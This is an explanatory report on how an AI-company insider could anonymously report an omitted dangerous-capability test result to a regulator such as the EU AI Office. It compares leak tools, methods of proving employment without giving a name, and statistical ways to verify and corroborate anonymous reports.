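The internet provider learns only that the engineer reads The Guardian. An examiner who seizes the phone finds an encrypted file, but every user has one, whether or not they have written to a journalist. On phones with a suitable security chip, three random words from a list of 7,776 protect the file. That gives about 470 billion combinations, and the chip limits an attacker to roughly one guess a second, so trying them all would take more than 14,000 years. About half of Android phones lack the chip, and their users get five words instead.

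CoverDrop carries only text. Spyware on the phone can record what the engineer types, and an examiner who copies the phone's storage twice may be able to tell that the engineer has used CoverDrop by comparing the copies. The engineer must also trust The Guardian, because anyone with the CoverNode's keys could separate real messages from dummies and help trace their senders. The newspaper replaces those keys often, and each works for only two weeks.

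An app's large number of users can also give a source a false sense of safety. Suppose a Guardian reporter asks the company about the missing test result, and only one of the twelve people who opened the report has the app. The app's other users around the world then give that person little cover.

### What each observer can learn

The table applies if the engineer uses their own device at home and gives no name. "Operator" means whoever runs the server. For SecureDrop and CoverDrop, the operator is also the organization that reads the message.

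| Tool | Employer that later examines the device | Internet provider | Operator | Court with power over the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDrop | Use of Tor | Use of Tor | Content | Content |
| GlobaLeaks through Tor | Use of Tor | Use of Tor | Content, if it alters the software | Content |
| Hosted portal in an ordinary browser | Contact, if browsing history remains | Contact | IP address, which could reveal identity; EQS says no content | Content; identity, if anyone kept the IP address |
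| Signal | Contact and any remaining content | Use of Signal | Phone number, which could reveal identity | Contact and any remaining content; identity, if the recipient has the number |
| CoverDrop | Use of the news app | Use of the news app | Content; identity, if it misuses its keys | Content; identity, if it obtains keys and traffic records in time |

### Audits and evidence of use

Independent testers have repeatedly examined the open-source tools. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* (2024) covered SecureDrop's servers, software supply chain and privacy. X41's *SecureDrop Audit Final Report* considered attacks on journalists, such as a fake leak that exploits the program used to open it. SecureDrop uses an isolated laptop because of this danger.

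An audit of GlobaLeaks by Radically Open Security (2019) found ordinary mistakes. The software did not use encrypted web connections by default, gave recipients a default password and did not lock accounts after repeated wrong guesses. These findings are old, and *Penetration Test Report* (Grönke and Bointon, 2022) describes a later test of the software and of the security practices of whistleblowers and administrators. 7ASecurity audited CoverDrop, but its public report dates from 2023, two years before The Guardian deployed the system.

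EQS says that PwC has audited Integrity Line's data protection and that outside firms regularly test its security. The EQS security page doesn't include the findings, so a whistleblower has to rely on the certificates.

There is little evidence of how much these tools are used. A forum post, *SecureDrop review*, puts the number of media organizations running SecureDrop at about 75. EQS claims more than 14,000 customers, but most run internal company hotlines. Neither figure shows how many people sent a report or stayed hidden. Some tech and government insiders do seek help. Psst told GIJN that it received about 100 requests in its first year, 55 of them through a trial version of its encrypted safe.

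### Why encryption is seldom what fails

Nobody has published a count of sources exposed through each kind of mistake. The known cases mostly involve a device, a document or somebody's conduct. The Harvard student used the wrong network. In Reality Winner's case, the news site helped investigators by giving the government a copy of the leaked report to verify. Creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out. In March 2025 the US national security adviser added a magazine editor to a Signal group where officials were discussing an attack on Yemen, so the editor read the messages even though the encryption worked.

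Attackers have good reason to bypass encryption, because a message has to be readable on the devices at both ends, and reading it there is far easier than breaking a cipher. This may be less common than public cases suggest, since an intelligence agency that could break a cipher would try to hide that ability. But a company looking for a leaker is much more likely to have access logs than a secret way to break encryption.

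Documents carry identifying information that no submission tool controls. GlobaLeaks keeps hidden file data, such as the author's name, by default because it considers the data part of the evidence. The ECB tells anonymous sources to remove such data themselves. Both policies are reasonable, but an engineer who doesn't know which one applies could upload their own name. Even after the hidden data is removed, the facts in the document could still identify the source.

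Recipients could prevent some of these mistakes with better instructions. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) criticizes newsroom guides for listing acceptable channels without explaining metadata or helping sources work out their anonymity set, the group of people who could plausibly be the source. The New York Times page it examines offers WhatsApp, Signal, post and email. A source could follow such a page exactly and still be identified because no one else had opened the file.

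### What a regulator, a law firm and a nonprofit should use

A regulator needs an inbox for follow-up questions, support for several languages and a record of each case, all of which either GlobaLeaks or a hosted portal can provide. GlobaLeaks with Tor required is safer for reports about frontier developers, because they have the technical skill to investigate a leak thoroughly. But it would turn away people who find Tor intimidating, so the AI Office's choice of an ordinary portal is defensible. The Office could easily improve the portal by adding a Tor address and giving it a less revealing name.

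To contact a law firm, a Signal message followed by a meeting is usually enough. A tool that hides the client's name has limited use because the lawyer will normally need it. Privilege already protects the conversation, although in the United States it does not usually cover the client's identity. Disappearing messages need care because a client who expects a lawsuit may have a duty to preserve evidence.

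SecureDrop best suits a nonprofit that wants documents from strangers and can maintain two servers, a dedicated firewall and several separate laptops. Even at The Guardian, a small technical team handles SecureDrop for the reporters, which slows replies. An organization with three staff should not try to run it. It could instead keep one phone solely for Signal and take short text messages through a professionally hosted GlobaLeaks site. Hush Line, a simpler web form, is another option, but it encrypts messages only if the recipient has added an encryption key. A small group should ask for no documents in a first message, and should name two people to answer messages so that one can cover when the other is away.

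CoverDrop suits none of them at present, because it needs an app that many people already have for another reason. Having a whistleblower law firm's app would itself be evidence of contact. *Express* (2019), a research design, suggests a way around this. Large news sites would make their visitors' browsers send dummy messages to a shared system, and smaller organizations could then receive real messages hidden among the dummy ones.

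With the tools that exist now, the engineer should use the EU's portal through Tor Browser on a personal computer at home, and send a short text with no attachments. They should also memorize the login details or keep them somewhere safe, because if they lose access to the inbox, the AI Office may have no way to ask them a question before the release.

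## Proving that a source works at a company without learning who it is

An unsigned report from the engineer would look to the AI Office much like one a stranger made up. The engineer could solve this by giving a name, but would then no longer be anonymous. The Office needs a proof of affiliation, which shows that a source works or worked at a named company without revealing the source's name.

Ideally, nobody outside the company could produce the proof, and it would look the same whichever employee made it. At a company with 4,000 staff, the recipient would then have only a 1 in 4,000 chance of guessing the author from the proof alone. The proof should also be tied to one report, so that nobody can copy it and attach it to another. The employer must not notice that anyone has made a proof.

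### Why a badge or a work email fails

In January 2026, a self-described software engineer claimed on Reddit that an unnamed food delivery company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and used it to offer them worse-paid work. The journalist Casey Newton asked him to prove who he was. According to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the man sent a photo of an Uber Eats badge with no name on it and, the next day, an 18-page "Confidential" document. Both were fake. Newton could tell the badge was fake because it was made with Google's Gemini, which can detect a watermark in its own images. He might not have detected a fake made with a different image generator.

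Even a photo of a real badge is weak evidence, because if the name and face are covered, anyone could have taken the picture. A visible serial number would also let the company look up the owner.

An email from a work account is much harder to fake, but it shows the recipient the sender's name and leaves a copy with the employer. Many websites check a work address by sending it a confirmation link. Nora Trapp, an engineer at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, points out that this can also expose the source, because the employer has access to the account and could infer what the link is for.

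The simplest alternative is to trust somebody with the names. In February 2026, more than 450 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that about half withheld their names from the public, but all were verified as current employees. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the organizers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. As with the 2024 open letter, the anonymous signers probably had to trust the organizers with their names.

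The Applied Social Media Lab spent four months in 2025 working with Psst on tools that would make such trust unnecessary. It built three ways to prove affiliation.

### Connecting from the office

Large organizations own well-known blocks of IP addresses. Apple, for example, owns all the addresses that begin with 17, almost 17 million of them. A server contacted from one of these addresses can infer that the visitor is on Apple's network. But Apple runs that network and can generally see which sites people on it visit.

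The lab's prototype disguises the visit through domain fronting, which uses the delivery networks that carry traffic for many websites at once:

1. On the office network, the engineer's browser looks up a popular website and opens an encrypted connection to the delivery network that serves it.
2. Inside the encrypted connection, the browser asks for Psst's verification server instead.
3. The delivery network forwards the request.
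4. Psst's server checks that the visitor's IP address belongs to the company and returns a signed token, which states that an anonymous user was recently on the company's network.
5. The engineer uses the token later, from home.

The company sees a visit to a popular website. The delivery network can see the real destination, so it learns that someone at the company contacted Psst. Psst sees the IP address and the time. Trapp writes that the engineer can later use the token without revealing when they connected, but does not explain what stops Psst from recognizing a token it issued.

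Domain fronting may not hide the real destination on a work laptop, because the company may have installed a certificate that lets it decrypt the traffic. The engineer would have to use a personal phone on the office Wi-Fi. Domain fronting has also been harder to arrange since Google and Amazon blocked it on their networks in 2018.

Trapp concedes that smaller organizations have no address blocks of their own and that outsiders can often use a company's network. Psst's experience suggests that few outsiders pose as insiders at large tech companies, and Trapp expects lawyers or journalists to catch those who do. That makes the address check good enough for a first filter. But Google and Microsoft also rent computers to the public for a few cents an hour, so the server would have to distinguish the companies' office addresses from those of the rented computers.

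### Borrowing LinkedIn's check

LinkedIn and GitHub have already verified many people's work email addresses. The lab's browser extension uses TLSNotary, an open-source tool, to let the engineer reuse that verification.

A recording of an ordinary visit to LinkedIn would prove nothing, because the browser and the website share secret keys during the visit, and the engineer could use them to forge a reply from LinkedIn. TLSNotary normally prevents this by splitting the browser's keys between the browser and another computer, the notary. The browser cannot forge a reply without the notary, and the notary never sees the page. (Trapp writes that the process happens entirely on the user's device, which seems to overlook the notary's part.) The engineer then reveals only the part of the page that shows LinkedIn has verified an email address at the company, and hides the name and the rest of the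 address.

If the engineer does this at home, the company sees nothing new, though its mail server may hold LinkedIn's old confirmation message. LinkedIn sees a member viewing their own account. The verifier learns the company's domain, but the lab says its extension does not collect names. The verifier may also see the engineer's IP address, so the engineer should hide it.

The verifier also has to trust whoever runs the notary, because an impostor who controlled both computers could forge any page. Psst could avoid this risk by running the notary itself. This is probably the lab's best method for someone at a frontier developer, since it need not leave any new trace at work.

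### Emailing a grocery list

A company's mail server usually adds a cryptographic signature to outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM, which helps other servers reject forged mail. Anyone can check the signature against a key the company publishes.

The signature shows that a message passed through the company's server, but not that the person presenting it wrote it. If the signature were enough, anybody who had received an email from the company could pass as an employee. The lab's tool therefore generates a random grocery list. The engineer sends the list from a work account to a personal one, downloads the message and uploads it to the tool. The tool's server checks the signature, looks for the list and issues a credential showing that the holder has an address at the company. If each list had ten items chosen from 200, there would be about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible lists, so an old email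 would practically never match.

The company sees an employee emailing themselves a grocery list, which is unlikely to look suspicious. But the company may keep a copy, and the lab has published the tool's code. An investigator could study how the tool makes its lists and search the company's mail for messages that fit the pattern, each of which would show the sender's name. Trapp says the tool could use many other kinds of message, which would make such a search harder.

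The personal email provider sees the same message. The verifying server receives more than it needs, because the uploaded email includes the engineer's work address and usually their name. The credential can omit both, but in the process Trapp describes, whoever runs the server could read them first.

An outsider might also trick the company into signing the grocery list. Many support desks send automatic replies that quote the customer's message, and a reply quoting the list would carry a valid signature. The tool would need to reject such replies. Trapp mentions additional checks but doesn't specify them.

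### Ring signatures

An ordinary digital signature identifies the person who signed. *How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) introduced the ring signature, which proves that someone on a list signed without revealing who. In the paper's example, a minister called Bob wants to convince a journalist that a story about the prime minister comes from the cabinet. He lists every minister, including himself, and signs with his own secret key and everyone else's public keys. The other ministers do not need to agree or even know.

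Each public key defines a calculation, g, that anyone can do but only the holder of the secret key can undo. For a ring of three people, the signature contains their public keys, a starting number v, and the numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃. The journalist computes y₁ = g₁(x₁), y₂ = g₂(x₂) and y₃ = g₃(x₃), then checks that:

E(y₃ ⊕ E(y₂ ⊕ E(y₁ ⊕ v))) = v

Here E encrypts with a key calculated from the message, and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. The calculation must start and end at v, which makes it a ring.

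Suppose Bob is the second person on the list. He chooses v, x₁ and x₃ at random and computes y₁ and y₃. Only one value of y₂ will now close the ring. Bob finds it by working forwards from the start and backwards from the end, then uses his secret key to turn y₂ into x₂. An outsider with none of the three secret keys could not take this last step. x₂ looks as random as x₁ and x₃, so even someone with unlimited computing power could not tell which of them required a secret key. A journalist who guessed would have a 1 in 3 chance of picking Bob. Nobody can reuse the signature for another story, because a different message would produce a different key for E.

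Signing and checking take little extra work for each name, but the signature has to include the whole list. With common 2,048-bit keys, the signature for a ring of 4,000 staff would be about 2 megabytes. Bob also has to send the story through an anonymizing service, since the signature doesn't hide his internet connection.

Rivest and colleagues contrast this with an older design, the group signature, in which a manager issues the keys and can identify the signer. A group signature would be useless to an insider if the employer were the manager.

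Ring signatures require everyone on the list to have a public key, and few AI staff have one that outsiders can connect to their name. According to *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools*, a forum post, the only real use of ring signatures so far is in the cryptocurrency Monero. The post recommends keys from the social network Nostr, but its author does not expect many OpenAI or Anthropic employees to join. The tool for signing with those keys has also had no formal security audit. A commenter suggests the keys behind Signal accounts, though somebody would have to confirm that each account belonged to an employee. GitHub seems more promising because it publishes the keys that programmers upload for logging in.

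The post also links to a message signed by either its author or Edward Snowden. Nobody can prove which of them signed it, but anyone would guess it was the post's author. People would likewise suspect Bob if he were the only minister known to dislike the prime minister.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the statement is that the author of a message has a work account at a particular company.

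StealthNote, a public message board, uses Google accounts to show that a poster works at a company without revealing who they are. *StealthNote* (Lisa A., 2025), published on the website of the blockchain company Aztec, explains the process. When someone signs in with a work account, Google returns a signed token that contains their name, email address and company domain. StealthNote arranges for the token to include a hash, a short code calculated from the message. The user's browser then generates a proof that it has a token that was signed by Google and contains this domain and hash. The token never leaves the device. Anybody can check the proof, and the hash ties it to the message.

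StealthNote's server receives the company's domain and the message. *Nozee*, which describes an earlier board like StealthNote, points out that this is better than Blind, a workplace forum that asks for the user's work email. But Google still learns that the account signed in to StealthNote. The employer may find out too, because companies with Google business accounts can monitor which outside apps their staff sign in to. An engineer with a dangerous secret should therefore not use StealthNote.

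BitDegree reports that StealthNote's early users came from crypto organizations such as the Ethereum Foundation and from universities including Columbia and Cornell, and that most of their posts were short greetings or messages of support. *zkLogin* (2024), a design for signing in to blockchain accounts, would also let employees reveal only their email domain.

Zero-knowledge proofs could also fix the main weakness of the grocery-list method. The engineer's computer would check the email and prove that the email had a valid signature and the right list, so the verifying server would never receive the name.

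### Hard cases

| Method | Former employee | Contractor | Company that logs outgoing mail | Impostor with a stolen account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office network | Fails without access to the network | Works on the office network | No email to find | May pass if the account gives remote access |
| TLSNotary | Works if LinkedIn or GitHub verified the address before they left | Works with a verified company address | No new email to find | Passes with a stolen LinkedIn or GitHub account |
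| DKIM | Fails unless they made the credential before leaving | Works with a company address | Has a copy of the list and the sender's name | Passes |
| Ring signature | Works if the list includes their key | Works if the list includes their key | No email to find | Fails without a secret key |
| Proof from a work sign-in | Fails once the company closes the account | Works with a company account | No email, but may record the sign-in | Passes |

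Former employees make verification harder for the recipient too. A LinkedIn account may show that someone once had a company email address without showing when they left. Someone who left two years ago can still be an insider, but cannot have first-hand knowledge of a test run last week.

Contractors often have the same kind of email address as permanent staff, so a proof based on the address may not distinguish the two. This may not matter to the AI Office, since contractors can use its tool, but it should matter to a Californian recipient, because SB 53 may not protect contractors.

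No method protects a source much at a company with three employees. Even with a perfect proof, a random guess has a 1 in 3 chance of identifying the source, and the company's chance is probably much higher once it reads the report. A large company can have the same problem when few people are at work. If the engineer uses the network method on a Sunday night, with only three people in the building, Psst's record of the time could be nearly as revealing as a name.

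The most worrying impostor is the employer, which controls its own network, mail server and staff accounts. Its investigators could easily produce a valid proof and pose as a concerned colleague. A recipient should therefore never tell a verified source what other people at the company have reported.

One person may also be able to make several proofs and look like several sources. Some ring signatures prevent this with a tag that shows when the same person has signed twice, without identifying them. This would be useful for the lab's Rendezvous Protocol, which requires a credential with each report and releases reports only when enough of them match.

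### What is ready to use

The lab's three methods are prototypes. The DKIM tool has a live demo, and code for the other two is public. Psst built its first safe on Hush Line, and Jones reported in August 2025 that it was developing a new version with a university lab. People answer a few questions for Psst's legal team before they deposit anything in the live Psst Safe, but there appears to be no public evidence that it uses any of the three methods. StealthNote has had real users. Ring signatures work well in Monero but do not yet work well for AI staff.

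The engineer does not need to wait for any of this, because a lawyer can vouch for an unnamed client. Cryptographic proof would be more useful to someone who has no lawyer or does not want to trust one with their name.

Proof that the engineer works at the company doesn't show that they have seen the test report. Any of their 4,000 colleagues could produce the same proof, and most of them have never seen the report. A ring signature using the keys of the twelve people who opened it that week could show access, but the engineer would need to know who the other eleven were and accept a 1 in 12 chance of being identified by a random guess. Even then, the signature wouldn't show that the engineer's account is true, since any of the twelve could have misread the result or lied about it.

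## Testing whether an anonymous report is true

The AI Office can check much of the engineer's report without knowing who wrote it. Proof of affiliation would show only that the author works at the company. The test, summary and model described in the report can all provide evidence that doesn't depend on the author's word. The hard part is getting that evidence without helping the company identify the engineer.

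### Checks that need no name

The easiest check is whether the report is consistent with itself and with how such tests work. For example, if each of the 40 problems is marked right or wrong, no model can score 76%. This check catches careless inventions, but it will miss careful ones and may fail an honest source with a poor memory. A contradiction is therefore a reason to ask the source again before rejecting the report.

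Public information can confirm parts of the engineer's story. The previous model's score of 12 out of 40 might appear in the documentation the company published with that model. If the engineer gives an unannounced release date and the company later confirms it, the engineer must have had some inside knowledge. But hundreds of colleagues may also have known the date, so knowing it is weak evidence that the engineer's account of the test is true.

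Documents prove less than they used to, as the 18-page fake in the food delivery hoax showed. A recipient learns more from details it can later compare with the original, such as the title, the page count or one figure in a particular table. A source who has the file can also send a hash of it. If the company later hands over a file with the same hash, the source almost certainly had that exact file. The recipient must keep the hash secret, because a company that marks each reader's copy could calculate the hash of every copy and find the source's copy.

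Reports about AI have an unusual advantage because someone else can often repeat the behaviour. A government institute with access to the new model could give it 40 fresh problems of the same difficulty. The institute would need a version with the safeguards switched off, which the public never gets. Chance alone could move the engineer's score of 31 to anywhere between about 24 and 38, so a score of 27 would support the report and a score of 12 would not. Even a low score would not disprove the report, because the company may have changed the model. A high score would show that the model is dangerous, but not that anyone left the result out of a summary.

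The Office can ask about the summary through the anonymous inbox. Open questions, such as how the engineer knows what the summary contained, work best. A leading question suggests its own answer and reveals what the Office already knows, which matters if the writer is really one of the company's investigators. The best questions have answers the Office can check and an outsider could not guess.

Many anonymous sources never see follow-up questions. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* found that, at the median organization, reporters returned to only 31% of the anonymous reports made in 2025. A recipient should therefore put its most important questions on the submission form.

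### Asking for records without exposing the source

The company's own records are the best evidence of the omission. Suppose the Office writes, "Please send the biological-risk test that your release summary leaves out." The company could then tell that the source was one of the five people who had read both documents. A wider request can obtain the same file while revealing much less about the source. The table assumes that 300 people work on biological-risk tests or on the release.

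| What the Office requests | Who could have prompted it | Suspects | Bits still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test missing from the summary | Readers of both documents | 5 | 2.3 |
| That test report, with no mention of the summary | People who opened it that week | 12 | 3.6 |
| All biological-risk tests of the model and all release summaries | Anyone who works on the tests or the release | 300 | 8.2 |
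| The same records from every developer before every release | Anyone, or nobody | 4,000 | 12.0 |

A routine request is the safest because the Office would have sent it anyway, so its arrival tells the company nothing.

Article 91 of the AI Act limits how wide a request can be, because the Commission has to state the request's purpose and specify the information it wants. A request for "all biological-risk tests of this model" is specific enough, and the Commission can give its purpose as checking compliance with the Act, without mentioning a source. A wide request also produces more to read, which is a problem with a release three weeks away.

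The company might leave the awkward file out of its reply. The Office would notice, because the engineer has told it that the file exists, but asking for that one file would expose the engineer. The Office could instead request a list of every test run, taken from the computing system's logs, and then ask for ten of the runs, including the missing one. The company could not easily tell which of the ten mattered.

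Recipients without legal powers don't have this option. A journalist who asks the company to comment on the omission reveals as much as the narrow letter does, and the company doesn't have to answer.

### The arithmetic of corroboration

Corroboration is support from evidence that does not depend on the first source. Its value is easiest to see in odds. The rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the claim is true ÷ chance of the report if it is false)

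Suppose the Office initially gives the engineer's claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and such a report is ten times as likely to arrive if the claim is true as if it is false. One report multiplies the odds by ten, and a second independent report multiplies them by ten again.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One report | 10 to 4 | 71% |
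| Two independent reports | 100 to 4 | 96% |
| Two reports, the second from someone who merely heard the claim from the first | About 10 to 4 | About 71% |

The person who heard the claim from the engineer would probably repeat it whether or not it was true, so their report adds almost no evidence. If the second person had seen part of the evidence, and their report was only twice as likely if the claim was true as if it was false, the probability would rise to 83%.

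The result also depends on the starting figure. If the Office thinks a claim has only a 2% chance of being true, one report raises the probability to 17% and two independent reports raise it to 67%. Both the starting figure and the factor of ten are judgements, so the results are less exact than they look.

Two honest people who have never spoken can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. If another of the five people who had read both documents also wrote to the Office, the second report would strongly support the claim that the summary omits the result, since each person could compare the documents. It would only weakly support the claim that the model is dangerous, because both people rely on the same test. If the test answers had leaked into the training data, both would be wrong. The Office can look for a common origin by asking each person how they know and by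 checking for shared errors, such as the same wrong date, which probably mean that the reports come from one source.

The number of accusers can be misleading when people act strategically. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a potential abuser and several potential victims. When the punishment is large compared with the benefit of the crime, having abused one person makes the abuser less willing to abuse another, while each victim is more willing to report if others do. Whether someone reports then depends heavily on what they expect others to do, and in the extreme a report reveals almost nothing about the crime. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) finds the same problem when a court adds up accusations to decide whether someone committed at least one offence, without specifying which, and punishes severely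 if so.

The engineer's case differs because several people saw the same omission, so one witness's knowledge does not make another's less likely. But if staff believe that the Office acts only after receiving two reports, they still have a reason to recruit a colleague, which would make the second report worth much less than the table suggests.

### How often anonymous reports hold up

Companies confirm anonymous reports less often than named ones. NAVEX analysed 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organizations that use its reporting systems. In the median organization, investigators fully or partly substantiated 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. The gap has hardly changed in recent years.

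Anonymity may explain only part of this gap, because people tend to stay anonymous when reporting matters that are hard to prove. About 40% of discrimination reports were anonymous, and organizations substantiated 32% of all discrimination reports. Only 8% of data privacy reports were anonymous, and organizations substantiated 74% of all data privacy reports. Organizations also substantiated web reports more often than hotline calls, at 39% against 33%, even though web reports were more often anonymous.

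The data could also make anonymous reports look better than they are, because NAVEX leaves out cases that organizations closed for lack of information. Investigators are probably more likely to close a case that way when they cannot interview the source.

These figures come from a vendor and cover companies' investigations of themselves, mostly into matters such as workplace conduct. The companies substantiated only 16% of retaliation reports, and they may have an interest in finding nothing in those cases. An outside recipient with AI expertise might do better or worse with reports about dangerous models. The 34% figure still shows that a recipient that ignored all anonymous reports would miss much real misconduct.

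### Learning from reports that nobody can verify

Sometimes there is no document or repeatable behaviour to check. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) study what an authority can learn then. Their model has a principal who can intervene (the regulator, in the engineer's case), an agent who may misbehave (a manager), and a monitor who sees what the agent does and can send the principal a message (the engineer).

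The manager can threaten to punish the engineer if the regulator intervenes. If the regulator intervenes after every report, and only after a report, the manager can tell from any intervention that somebody reported. The engineer can then avoid punishment by staying silent, so the threat works well and reports may stop.

The remedy is to make interventions less revealing. Suppose a regulator inspects every reported company and 20% of the others. A manager who thought there was a 5% chance that someone had reported the company would raise that estimate only to 21% on seeing an inspector. Staying silent also protects the engineer less, because an inspection may happen anyway. The routine requests for records described above would have a similar effect.

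*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this idea at a large garment maker in Bangladesh. Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers from two of its plants outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. About half the workers, chosen at random, were asked in the ordinary way. For the rest, the system recorded every "yes" correctly but changed 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". Interviewers explained this before asking the questions, so these workers knew they could deny having complained.

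The team analysed 2,143 responses after dropping 101 collected by an interviewer who had not followed the recording procedure and one from a worker under 18.

| Type of harassment | Reporting rate in the control group | Increase with garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points (45%) |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points (290%) |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points (271%) |

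The increases exclude the false "yes" answers that the system added. An extra four or five workers in every hundred is a substantial change, though the largest percentages look dramatic partly because so few workers in the control group reported anything.

Older surveys asked people to add the noise themselves, such as by rolling a die and answering "yes" on certain numbers. Frightened respondents often ignore the die and say "no", so Boudreau and colleagues had the system do the switching. They acknowledge that the reassuring script, rather than the garbling, could have produced some of the effect. But workers in both groups answered a later sensitive question, which was not garbled, at about the same rate, which is evidence against this.

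### Recovering the true rate

Researchers can remove the added noise from the total, though not from any one person's answer. If t is the share of people who chose "yes", r the recorded share and g the share of "no" answers recorded as "yes", then r = t + g(1 − t). Rearranging gives the estimator:

t = (r − g)/(1 − g)

Suppose a regulator asks 1,000 AI staff whether they have seen a dangerous test result left out of a release summary, with g set at 20%. The system records 260 "yes" answers, so r is 26%. The estimated share who actually said "yes" is (0.26 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 7.5%, or 75 people. The other 185 are the expected 20% of the 925 who said "no". If the list of answers leaked, anyone recorded as "yes" could truthfully say that 71% of the people recorded that way had said "no".

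This would work badly for the engineer's twelve readers. The system would record an average of 2.4 "yes" answers if none of them had seen an omission and 3.2 if one had, and chance alone often changes the total by more than that 0.8 difference. Fixing the number of switched answers in advance, as the team in Bangladesh tried to do, makes the estimate more precise but offers less protection if the data leak.

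A bare "yes" is also much less useful here than in a harassment survey. The system can easily generate a false "yes", but not a false report detailed enough to hide the engineer's. The garment workers knew what had happened to them, whereas AI staff are often unsure whether what they saw was dangerous. The company in Bangladesh had asked for the research and supplied the phone numbers. An AI developer might refuse to cooperate, and its staff might not trust a garbling system whose code they could not inspect.

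The information is also too noisy to justify severe measures. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), an account by the same researchers, suggests responses such as training a supervisor or reviewing their work more thoroughly, with further investigation required before a dismissal. A regulator could reasonably use a high rate of "yes" answers at one developer to decide where to inspect, but it could not stop a release because of a garbled "yes".

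### Mistakes, malice and forgery

If the engineer's report is false, the most likely reason is probably an honest mistake, since a later run or a correction could explain the omission. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report wrong information by honest mistake and requires member states to penalize those who lie. Those penalties are unlikely to deter an anonymous liar who can't be traced.

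Malicious reports are more likely when someone can gain from them. Boudreau and colleagues considered whether workers might falsely accuse supervisors to take their jobs. They compared workers who had enough schooling for promotion with those who did not, and found no consistent difference in how much garbling increased reporting. This result is reassuring, but it comes from one factory, where a complaint changed only a statistic. A report that could delay a rival's model or move a share price would be much more tempting to fake. A recipient can reduce the temptation by responding to an unverified report with a request for records, because a liar gains very little from that.

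Anyone can now use a language model to forge a fluent report with plausible technical detail and matching documents, so good writing and internal consistency are weaker evidence than they were. If forgeries made a false report twice as likely to arrive, the factor of ten in the corroboration example would fall to five, and one report would raise the probability that the claim is true from 20% to only 56%.

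One forger could also pose as ten colleagues by writing in different styles, so a recipient should count accounts as independent reports only if it has evidence that different people wrote them. Even forgeries that fool nobody take time to dismiss. If each took two hours, 500 would keep the three people who receive the AI Office's reports busy for about eight weeks.

An honest source may have used a model to disguise their style, so it would be a mistake to reject any text that looks machine-written. It is better to check the company's records for details in the report that a forger could not know, such as the name of a test run or the page count of an internal document.

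### Fairness to the accused

The person who wrote the summary has a lot to lose from a false report and cannot question an anonymous accuser. The Office can largely avoid this problem by basing its findings on records and repeated tests. Once it has both the test report and the summary, it no longer needs the engineer's word for what the summary omits, and the company can dispute the documents directly. The Office should not impose a penalty based on the engineer's word alone.

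Less drastic steps need less proof. A 71% chance that the claim is true is too low to justify a fine, but it is enough to justify a request for records. It could also justify asking the company to hold the release for a few days, because a short delay would do little harm compared with the alleged danger, a biological weapon.

Requiring a second accuser would protect innocent people, but it could leave real misconduct uninvestigated. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that among production teams where at least one worker reported sexual harassment, only 8% had a second worker who did. An omission with five witnesses has more people who could report it, but four of them may be too frightened to write. One report should therefore be enough to start an inquiry, even if reaching a conclusion requires more evidence.

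The accused also needs a chance to explain. Without mentioning the missing result, the Office can ask the company how it chooses which results go into its summaries. If the company says it drops results from faulty tests, the Office can ask for the record of each fault and check its date, in case someone wrote it after the request arrived. The EU directive requires national authorities to protect the identity of the accused during an investigation, and the AI Office should do the same. If the records show that the test was faulty, the Office should close the case and tell the company and, through the inbox, the engineer.

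## Holding a report until another one matches it

A second report would make the engineer's account more convincing, but asking colleagues whether they plan to report would reveal that the engineer plans to. An information escrow avoids this. An intermediary holds each report, unread or unforwarded, until a condition agreed in advance is met, usually that somebody else deposits a matching report.

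### The problem of going first

The theory comes from *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012), a law article mainly about sexual harassment at universities. It describes a familiar pattern in which nobody complains about a harasser for years, then one person does and others quickly follow. The article gives two reasons people avoid going first. A lone accuser is easier to discredit and punish, and cannot know whether anyone will back them up. People may also doubt that what happened to them was wrong until they learn that others objected to the same thing. The second reason probably matters even more for AI staff, since many in AIWI's survey doubted their ability to judge a risk.

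In the proposed escrow, a victim deposits a complaint with a trusted intermediary, who forwards it to the authorities only when the number of complaints about the same person reaches a threshold. The threshold includes the first complaint, so a threshold of two means each depositor needs one match. Depositors don't know whether they are the first or the one who triggers the release, and the authorities receive all the complaints together. Copycat complaints are also less likely, because nobody outside the escrow has heard about the first one.

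Ayres and Unkovic simulated this for professors who harass between one and four students. After informally asking professors and students for their guesses, they assumed that one victim in ten would complain alone. They also assumed that if an escrow existed, 15% of the victims who would have stayed silent would use it, and so would 5% of those who would have complained directly.

| Harassing professors | Chance of investigation without escrow | With escrow, threshold of two |
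|---|---|---|
| All | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| With one victim | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| With four victims | 34.4% | 40.7% |

About three-quarters of the deposits went unmatched. With a threshold of three, that share rose to 97%, and harassers were slightly less likely to face an investigation than with no escrow. The escrow also did slight harm when most victims were already willing to complain alone. When 70% were willing, it reduced the chance of an investigation from 94.6% to 93.8%.

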